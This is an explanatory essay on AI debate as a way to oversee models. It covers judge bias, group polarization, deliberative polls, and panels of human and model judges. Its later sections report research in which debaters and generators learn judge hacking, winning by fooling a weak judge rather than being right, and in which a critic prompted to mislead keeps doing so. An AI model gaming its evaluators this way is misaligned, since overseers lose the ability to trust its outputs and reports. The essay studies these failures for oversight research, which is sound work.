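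They also show how an experiment can make human supervision look better than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had reported that people who chatted with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. But people could achieve this by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows 40 answers out of 100 and can only guess between two options on the others, which gives 70 correct answers on average. If the model is right on 70 per cent of every kind of question, the two together get

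40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82

without the person ever spotting a flaw in what the model says. On questions too hard for the person to know any of the answers, the pair would do no better than the model. Recchia and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the original transcripts, where people exchanged fewer messages with the model on factual questions they got right than on those they got wrong. Easy questions may also simply have needed less discussion.

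This is a reason to be cautious about telling debate judges which answer the model would have chosen, because they may stop looking for the model's mistakes. To reduce the risk, the experimenter could have the judge read the debate and record a probability first, then reveal the model's answer and how often it is right on similar questions. The experimenter could then see how much the judge's probability changed in response to the model's reputation alone.

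### Judges with no view to defend

Judges who start without an opinion can still favour a side for poor reasons. Liu and colleagues gave 369 people one debate each about a fictional detective case and asked them to name the culprit. The researchers kept the evidence the same and changed only how one side presented its argument. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

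This is fairly direct evidence of persuasion bias. The measured effect is probably larger than ordinary variation in style would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one model judge. But a debater trained to win would also go through many versions and keep whatever worked.

Judges who correctly identified which side had the altered presentation chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other explanations. Careful judges may be more likely both to spot the altered presentation and to cite physical evidence, so neither comparison proves that a warning or a checklist would help. But it would cost little to test whether judges do better when they have to name the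 deciding piece of evidence before they give a verdict.

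## Group discussion, deliberative polls and panels of judges

A single judge can be biased or miss the decisive quotation, so developers might have several judges read the same debate. The judges could vote with or without discussing it first. Discussion lets them share what each has noticed, but psychologists have found that it can also make a group more extreme and more certain, depending on who is in the group and on the rules of the discussion.

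### How discussion can make a group more extreme

In 1969, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French secondary-school students rate their attitudes on a scale from −3 to +3, first alone, then in a group that had to agree on one rating, then alone again. The students started out mildly favourable to their president, Charles de Gaulle, and mildly unfavourable to Americans. After the discussion they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. The change also appeared in their final private ratings, so they had not simply gone along with the group in public.

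In group polarization, members of a group move further in the direction they already leaned after a discussion. Discussing the same topic can therefore move different groups in opposite directions. In *Social Psychology*, Myers (2015) describes a 1970 experiment in which high-school students discussed racial issues. Discussion increased prejudice in groups that began with high levels of it and reduced it in groups that began with little.

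For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from Boulder, Colorado, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They met in small groups with people from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers add that opinions within the groups became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

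The participants in the Colorado experiment mostly agreed with one another before they started, so it shows how discussion affects like-minded people but not how it affects people who disagree.

### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

One explanation is that people are persuaded by new arguments. In a group that leans one way, members mostly know arguments for that side. When they pool what they know, each hears new reasons for the view they already held. The other explanation is social comparison. People want others in the group to think well of them, so when they discover which way the group leans, they move that way, sometimes a little further than everyone else.

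Researchers can separate the effect of knowing what others think from the effect of hearing their arguments. They tell people only the others' views, or give them the arguments without saying who holds which view. In 1986, the psychologist Daniel Isenberg combined results from studies published between 1974 and 1982. He concluded that both effects contribute to polarization and that arguments tend to have the larger one.

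A small example shows how arguments alone can move a group. Suppose four judges have read the debate about why Ilse sold her boat. Each has noticed two points in favour of fear and one in favour of the debt, and each point multiplies the odds of its answer by 1.5. Every judge then starts with odds of fear of

(1.5 × 1.5) / 1.5 = 1.5

which is a probability of 60 per cent. If no two judges noticed the same point, the panel as a whole has eight points for fear and four for the debt. Once the judges have told each other everything, their odds of fear are

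1.5⁸ / 1.5⁴ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06

or about 84 per cent. All four have become much surer of the answer they already preferred.

If two of the judges had instead noticed two points for the debt and one for fear, they would start at 40 per cent, and the panel's average would be 50 per cent. The pool would then contain six points on each side, and everyone would finish at 50 per cent. The judges would move closer together, but the panel's average would not change.

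If eight to four fairly summarises the evidence, the like-minded panel is right to conclude 84 per cent, and its judges were too cautious before they talked. But if the debate contained four more good points for the debt that none of them noticed, they should be at 50 per cent, and talking has made them more confident without good reason.

If all four judges had noticed the same three points, they would have nothing new to tell each other and should stay at 60 per cent. Any shift would have to come from social comparison or from counting the same points more than once.

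The pool can also become more one-sided as people talk. Sunstein (2000) quotes a description of group members becoming reluctant to mention facts that go against the emerging consensus. A judge who noticed the price of the boat might keep quiet about it after hearing three others agree on fear.

Sometimes one side is easier to argue. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and found that juries awarded systematically more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes arguments for higher awards more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. If they are right, giving both sides equal time would not be enough to prevent such a shift.

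### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. The organisers prepare briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with different views checks them for balance and accuracy.
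2. The organisers survey a random sample of the public before anyone in it has seen the materials. Where possible, a control group answers the same questions but takes no further part until the final survey.
3. The sample comes together, usually for a long weekend. The organisers assign people at random to small groups, each with a moderator.
4. Each group agrees on questions for experts who disagree with one another. The experts answer them in sessions that everyone attends.
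5. At the end, participants fill in the same questionnaire again in private.

Nobody asks the groups to reach a consensus, and moderators discourage shows of hands, so participants have one less reason to give in to the majority. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that everyone in a group starts with the same opinion and arguments.

The discussion seems to matter as well as the information. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

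### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. A control group of 844 stayed at home. Over a long weekend, the participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals before and after, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

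The organisers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats gave the lowest or highest possible rating, at least 15 per cent of Republicans gave the opposite extreme, and most of the others who took a side were on the same side as their own party's extreme raters.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the two parties' average ratings moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some changes were as large as about 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the strictest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group hardly changed.

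The researchers also combined the 26 ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the participants' averages.

| Issue area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

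The averages on all five topics started slightly on the liberal side of 5. Four then moved further in that direction, while on the economy participants moved toward the middle. The parties also came closer together. Group polarization would produce the shift on the four topics, but so would better arguments on the liberal side.

Ten months later, most of the change had gone. When participants are compared with the control group, the weekend seems to have had no lasting effect on their policy opinions, although it did affect how they voted a year later. Fishkin and colleagues don't see the reversion as a problem, because a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Similarly, a judge only needs to be right when giving the verdict.

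### Whether the small groups polarize

Researchers who run deliberative polls tested this with data from 21 of them, held in Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. The data cover 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, with 2,601 group-issue pairs in all. For each pair, they put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how far the group's average moved toward the end it started nearer to. A group that started at 0.6 and finished at 0.65 polarized by 0.05.

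Groups polarized in 45.4 per cent of cases, and the average movement was −0.022, slightly toward the middle. This change is tiny, about what a group of twenty would show if four or five members each moved 0.1 toward the middle. But individual participants changed their minds by about 0.2 on average, so inattention alone doesn't explain the groups' stability. Group members' views became more alike in 59.5 per cent of cases, but only slightly.

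Some of the movement toward the middle may be a statistical artefact. A group can look extreme in the first survey partly because several members happened to give unusually strong answers that day. Such a group will tend to look less extreme in the second survey even if nobody's views have changed. This effect could hide a small amount of real polarization but is unlikely to hide a large amount.

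The result is compatible with the Colorado experiment. In Boulder and Colorado Springs, each group contained people with similar politics and no one to supply the other side's arguments. Deliberative polls mix people at random and give them both sides in writing. Mixed membership may not be necessary, though. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) cites recent work in which even like-minded groups became less extreme when the discussion had enough structure.

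Fulay and Roy also tried using a language model to supply the missing arguments in a student assembly on making a campus more sustainable, where all 19 delegates were already keen on the subject. Based on the discussion, the model generated fictional people with a stake in the decision, such as a small local business owner, who raised points the students had overlooked. The students said this prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and some of the points ended up in their questions for experts. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the model changed their views.

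### What the critics say

Some political theorists doubt that ordinary citizens can reason their way to good policy. Richard Posner called the idea a "pipe dream", and Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels called it a "fairy tale". America in One Room is a fair answer to the strongest version of this claim, since many participants departed from their party's position after hearing the arguments. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that such conditions are rare, because most political talk takes place among friends who agree, without briefing materials or a moderator. The Colorado result may be a better guide to those conversations. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* warns that polarization raises serious questions even about some democratic settings.

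It is also unclear which part of a deliberative poll prevents polarization, because the organisers change the membership, information, moderation and task all at once, then compare the participants with people who got none of these changes. In Stanford News (2021), Larry Diamond, one of the organisers of America in One Room, credited the empathy that people developed as they got to know one another. If he is right, balanced arguments alone would achieve less.

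Averages may also miss some effects of discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that people in deliberations take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, which rearranges opinions in ways that the usual measures of polarization may not detect. All of these measures track disagreement rather than accuracy. Participants who come to agree more on immigration policy are not necessarily closer to the truth, because the question may have no single correct answer.

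### What an AI debate has in common with a deliberative poll

In an AI debate, the debaters are like the competing experts in a deliberative poll, and the judge is like a participant.

| Deliberative poll | AI debate with assigned sides |
|---|---|
| Experts with opposing views | Two debaters with opposing answers |
| Briefing materials checked for balance and accuracy | Equal length limits; in some experiments, software checks quotations |
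| Private final questionnaire | Private verdict, if there is one judge |
| Random sample in mixed groups | Usually one judge, sometimes copies of one model |
| Moderated discussion | No moderator |
| No pressure to agree | Depends on the rules if there are several judges |

Assigning sides guarantees an advocate for the other answer, which the Colorado groups lacked. Group polarization is also a poor model for the debaters, because Alice and Bob are not a like-minded group moving toward a shared extreme. If Bob becomes more committed to the fear answer, the more likely causes are his one-sided preparation and his earlier speeches.

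A debate is also less reliably balanced than a deliberative poll. Equal word limits don't help much if one answer is easier to defend persuasively, as higher awards apparently were for the mock juries. A debate also has no neutral committee to remove a misleading argument before the judge reads it, so Alice has to expose it and may fail.

Balanced arguments can mislead a judge when one answer is wrong. If Alice and Bob each make six points and the judge only counts them, the judge will stay at 50 per cent even if the price of the boat outweighs everything Bob has said. Deliberative polls have less of this problem because both sides of a policy question usually have a reasonable case. A debate judge has to notice when one point matters much more than the others, and having several judges might make that more likely.

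### People who vote or talk after a debate

Sunstein (2005) compares ways for a group to reach a judgement, including averaging its members' private opinions and having them deliberate. Institutions usually choose deliberation. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with people who had read debates about supersonic aircraft and other technologies.

In the discussion condition, two to four people met with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes. Each person answered the question before the debate, after it, and again after the discussion. For voting, Carro and colleagues grouped answers that judges had already given and took the majority's answer, either counting every vote equally or giving more weight to confident judges.

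| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | none held |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | none held |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting figures give the accuracy of whole panels, and the discussion figures that of individual people. Only the two voting methods showed a statistically significant gain.

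Most of that gain comes from the debate rather than the vote. In the combined data, individual judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate, so a majority vote was only about one point better. Voting looks more impressive partly because it made the starting figure worse. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

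3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three judges answer independently, their majority is right more often than a single judge when each judge's chance of being right is above one half, and less often when it is below. Before the debate, about 47.5 per cent of individual answers were right, so a majority of three would be right about 46 per cent of the time. After the debate, 61.3 per cent were right, which raises the majority's figure to about 67 per cent. An individual gain of 14 points thus becomes a gain of 20 points for the panel, close to the 19 that Carro and colleagues observed.

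On questions where the debate misleads most people, adding judges to a vote makes the wrong verdict more likely. This is a reason to use a vote only when the judges are more often right than wrong.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense because confident judges were more accurate after the debate. Answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. But weighting beat a plain vote by only 2.8 percentage points, which is a net gain of two panels out of the 72 implied by the percentages.

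Talking after the debate made almost no difference to judges' accuracy. The percentages for discussion among people imply that 80 of 127 were right before they talked and 79 afterwards. The discussions were short, and everyone had read the same debate, so they may have had few new points to share. Deutsch and Gerard's students became much harder to sway once they had written down their answers, and the same may have happened to these judges, who had just recorded theirs. If so, recording verdicts first makes judges less open to good arguments in the discussion as well as bad ones.

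In the mixed condition, each person talked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which were told to argue for opposite answers. This was in effect a second short debate with assigned sides. The gain of about three points could be due to chance.

### Panels of identical models

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three or seven language models. In the standard panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 whose prompt gave it a true or a false general belief about the topic. The researchers split the beliefs two to one or four to three, and gave the majority the true belief in half of the panels.

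With this design, a panel that follows its majority will be right about half the time, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how good such panels would be in practice. Looking at which judges changed their answers is more useful.

Judges in three-judge panels disagreed more after the debate, then less after discussing it. Accuracy among judges with a true belief rose from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent after the debate, then fell to 84.7 per cent after the discussion. Among judges with a false belief, it fell from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent, then rose to 15.3 per cent. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, so discussion increased agreement without making the judges more accurate, as also happens when copies of one model debate each other.

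The agreement came mostly from conformity. When panels did not have to reach a consensus, 25.1 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2 per cent of those in the majority. When a consensus was required, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. Requiring a consensus also lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Nearly all of the drop was in panels where most judges had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

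In panels of three, lone judges with the right answer gave it up slightly more often than lone judges with the wrong answer (25.8 against 17.7 per cent). In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 per cent for minority judges with the right answer and 8.6 per cent for those with the wrong one. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That seems too strong, because the difference in three-judge panels was not significant once they allowed for confidence, and all of the judges were following instructions about what to believe. A judge told to hold a false belief may have kept it because it was playing a part, not because the false argument was better.

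### Panels of different models

Other panels mixed Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In mixed panels of seven, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The pattern among minority judges also reversed in the mixed panels of seven, where 27.8 per cent of those with a false belief switched to the right answer and only 11.1 per cent of those with a true belief gave it up.

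This is the best result for discussion among model judges, but the judges in these panels were already right 61.3 per cent of the time before they read the debate, so the debate and the discussion together added only three points. Conformity may explain part of the improvement, because a judge who gives in to the majority usually ends up with the right answer when most of the panel is right, as was more often the case in the mixed panels.

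Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different ages, occupations and other personal details, but gave none to the identical judges. So the benefit could come from the different models or from the personas. They did not test voting in mixed panels, which would have used less compute than discussion and might have worked as well. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three in any condition.

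### More talk without more extreme opinions

The Claude panels contained judges with opposite beliefs, so they could not show whether like-minded models polarize as people do. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) based a simulation on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Four copies of a language model started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of 1.5. They discussed a question until they agreed, then each gave a final rating. If they behaved like the French students, their average should have risen.

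The average barely moved across 24 runs with three models, with a mean change of −0.09. In 21 of the runs, the final average was between 1 and 2. The models seem to have settled on a compromise.

The researchers then tested whether adding one sentence to every participant's instructions would produce polarization. A sentence about preferring to say what one really thinks made the discussions two and a half times as long, but opinions stayed near the middle. A sentence about liking new arguments raised the final average by 0.19, too little to rule out chance. Only a sentence about not wanting to hold the group up clearly changed the average, lowering it by 0.23.

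Persuasive arguments theory may explain why the longer discussions had so little effect. Copies of one model can produce more or less the same arguments, so discussion adds few new ones, as with the four judges who had all noticed the same three points. The requirement to agree may also have encouraged compromise, although the French students had to agree as well. Such a simulation can't show how panels of AI judges would behave after a real debate, where there is evidence to weigh. But it suggests that developers shouldn't assume discussion among models has the same effects as discussion among people.

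### When judges make the same mistakes

A vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right majority verdict in

3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³ = 0.784

of cases, or 78.4 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, and two of the judges add nothing.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured where model judges fall between these extremes. They asked one model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and took a majority vote. The questions came from LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer can look better. They expressed the overlap in mistakes as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who are always right or wrong together.

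For models in the Qwen3 family, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97, and for MiniMax models it was between 0.66 and 0.71. Under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues used, voting loses almost all of its benefit well before the judges become identical. Three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time would have a majority accuracy of about 70.5 per cent if ρ were 0.68, and hardly above 70.0 per cent if it were 0.95.

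This model typically predicted the accuracy of real panels on LLMBar to within about 1 percentage point, while predictions that assumed the judges were independent were typically off by about 8 points. Yang and colleagues also give the example of Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3 per cent with one judge to 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. That example is less helpful, because a panel of independent judges who are each right less than half the time should become less accurate as it grows.

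Panels that combined models from different families still did worse than independent judges would have. Different developers may train on similar text and teach their models similar preferences. All the judges also received the same prompt, which could have misled them in the same way.

Human judges are presumably less alike than copies of a model, but on a panel they all read the same debate. A vote can correct one judge's lapse of attention, but it can't supply evidence that the debate left out. If Alice fails to quote the price of the boat, no judge will see it. Judges can also be swayed together, as when Bob uses a line about the storm that most people find moving.

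To make the mistakes less alike, we could run the debate several times with fresh copies of the debaters and give each judge a different transcript. Alice might miss the price in one debate and find it in the next. The judges could then vote or tell one another what they had read. Unlike the people in Carro and colleagues' discussions, each judge would have something new to say.

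## What happens when debaters are trained to win

In most of the debates described so far, fully trained models argued an assigned side, and nothing they learned about persuading the judge carried over to the next debate. Irving and colleagues, however, intended to train the debaters on the verdicts. After each verdict, training makes the kind of speech that won a little more likely, so the next copy of Bob starts with what earlier copies learned.

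This can turn a small persuasion bias into a habit. Suppose Bob uses an emotional quotation in 10 per cent of his speeches, and wins 40 per cent of the debates in which he does so and 30 per cent of the others. In a very simple model of training, each kind of speech becomes more common in proportion to how often it wins. The odds of an emotional quotation start at 1 to 9, and after ten rounds of training they are

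(1/9) × (40/30)¹⁰ ≈ 1.97

so Bob now uses one in about 66 per cent of his speeches. After twenty rounds, the figure is 97 per cent. The judge is no more biased than before, but the bias now affects almost every debate.

Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. An opponent could make these tactics less effective by exposing them. But the opponent also learns from the judge's verdicts and may find its own ways to exploit the judge's errors.

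### Training on assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate stories that the judge could not read. The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself, with each side assigned an answer. At each turn, it wrote two speeches for the same answer. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that answer. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

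The researchers trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo on earlier verdicts to serve as the judge, because the ordinary version was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time. In a tournament between versions of the debater, the one that had only imitated transcripts won 31 per cent of its debates, and the fully trained one won 67 per cent. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same training. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, and their win rate rose from 36 to 50 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate.

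Arnesen and colleagues also tested two ways of showing the judge both sides without a debate. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
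| A debate | 77% |

Judges therefore get 7 points of debate's 9-point advantage over a single consultant even when the two sides never reply to each other. The other 2 points may come from the replies or from the debaters' different training. Training is the more likely source, because judges did equally well after one turn, when no reply was possible.

After training, the debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the stories. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98 per cent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates correlated almost perfectly with those from the original judge (0.98), but the consultants' win rates correlated only moderately (0.51). Some of what the consultants learned apparently worked only on the judge they trained with.

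This is encouraging, but it may be partly because the judge couldn't read the story. Such a judge has good reason to reward quotations, so using more evidence also made debaters more persuasive. When the judge can see everything, debaters may gain more from other tactics.

### A generator and a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), tested whether training on debates improves a model's own answers. The study used mathematics problems and hid nothing from the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model supplies the approval that humans supply in RLHF. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better, and judge hacking is one form of it.

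A single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution to a competition-style problem, and the critic responded to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that the researchers never updated, then judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

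The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and their rewards always added up to 1. During debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, because nobody has them in the cases where debate would be most useful. For comparison, they trained the generator with the judge but no critic in one run, and rewarded it directly for true answers in another.

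Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write solutions that the judge would accept whether or not they were right. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge itself hadn't changed.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The formula is

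(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

where *TP* and *FN* are the correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the wrong solutions it accepts and rejects.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. Now suppose the generator learns to fool the judge, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The MCC falls to 0.20, while the generator's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, even though its solutions are no better.

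With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held up instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was also higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training on true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

or 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

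The 45 per cent figure is rough. The ceiling of 77.3 comes from a single training run, and if it were really 75.9, the bottom of its estimated range, the critic would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The 2-point gain comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.

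The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so won't know when to stop training. But some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two roles from disrupting each other's progress, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. These changes could delay judge hacking by themselves, but they explain the higher peak less easily.

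### How the reward gives the critic a side

The generator chose which answer to defend, and the critic could earn a reward only if the judge rejected that answer, much as in open debate. The critic had no randomly assigned answer and didn't need one of its own.

Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. The first made it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm a solution that had no important flaw. The second told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no mistake, it was to direct the judge to the part most worth checking rather than call the solution correct.

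With both prompts, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. An instruction to be honest made little difference because the critic was rewarded only for votes to reject the solution. If it confirmed a correct solution and all eight votes were to accept, it received nothing. If it raised a quibble and one vote changed to reject, it received 0.125.

So developers can leave a debater free to concede and still assign it a position through the reward. Bob's coin toss happens openly before the debate, but a critic may acquire its side gradually during training, while its prompt still tells it to be fair. To find out whether a trained debater has an assigned position, an experimenter should therefore check what it is rewarded for as well as its instructions.

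In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong final answers. Its accuracy was much lower at first, but it learned from the reward to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. The critic still made the judge more reliable. Solving the problem was apparently the easier way to win, whether the instruction was correct or misleading.

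The result for the critic was less reassuring. With a weakened judge, a critic prompted to mislead kept doing so throughout training because it worked. The generator's peak accuracy was about as high as in an ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable. The researchers consider all of this a mild test, since a model can drop an instruction more easily than an aim it acquired in training.

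### Word limits and the balance between the players

In early runs with no length limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it came to win on almost every problem. The judge was biased toward long responses, and the critic had the advantage of seeing the solution before it wrote. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in such runs. One would expect this, because a generator that loses whatever it answers has nothing to learn from.

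The researchers therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward if it wrote more. The generator's solution and both players' private reasoning had no limit. All three limits kept training stable, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

The drawback of a 150-word limit is that some mistakes take longer to explain. If Alice had only 50 words for the price of the boat, she might be able to say that it equals the debt but not explain why Bob's quotation is misleading. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. Debate's success in their experiment therefore depends partly on a rule that may also suppress good criticism.

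Even with true answers to learn from, the critic had trouble persuading the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have stuck too closely to its first verdict, or its votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

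Letting the generator reply to the critic can restore some balance. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge stayed reliable longest when the generator could reply, less long with a critic alone, and least long with no critic. With the reply, the generator came close to the accuracy it reached with the ordinary judge. In preliminary tests, the ordinary judge gained nothing from the extra round. The case for short debates may therefore not hold when a judge can't check the critic, because it may need to hear the other side again. With the extra speech, the generator also tried to persuade the judge more aggressively, even as the judge paid closer attention to the mathematics.

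### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran at about the same time, with less encouraging results. Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but judge hacking got worse because the critic learned to win with baseless criticisms.

A model could learn to answer better even from a judge that was becoming less reliable, depending on which player was fooling the judge. The table extends the invented example of 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

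| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 63 of 70 (90%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 84 | 0.61 |
| Generator fools the judge | 69 of 70 (99%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 72 | 0.20 |
| Critic fools the judge | 14 of 70 (20%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 43 | 0.21 |

When the critic fools the judge, most verdicts are wrong, but a correct solution is still six times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. When the generator fools the judge, more verdicts are right, but a correct solution is barely more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is nearly the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether training still rewards the generator for being right. Elasky and colleagues similarly argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a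 correct one only withholds a reward.

This makes the two experiments less contradictory than they look. Kenton and colleagues also found that the critic took over when nothing limited how much it could write. They suggest the results differed because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and the judge could already check the answers, so the researchers handicapped the model by restricting its reasoning. That is plausible, since a critic with few real mistakes to find has more incentive to invent some. But the experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

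A third group doubts that the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, approximated training with selection, which takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pairing of solution and critique. Selecting the solutions that did best with the judge imitates a generator trained to win, and selecting the most damaging critiques imitates a trained critic.

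Without a critic, when Arcadia selected more strongly for persuasive solutions to programming problems, the solutions won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic largely fixed this, even without selecting among its critiques. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference to overall accuracy on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Khan and colleagues also picked the most persuasive of several drafts, but they measured the judge's accuracy, while Arcadia measured how often the winning solutions were correct.

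Kenton and colleagues report nearly the opposite. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and they conclude that the generator and critic must train together. The results may differ because of how much the generator can learn. Selection only chooses among existing solutions to one problem, whereas a generator trained over many steps can discover what gets past a fixed critic and use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such general tactics. It also tested only 28 problems in its main experiments, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

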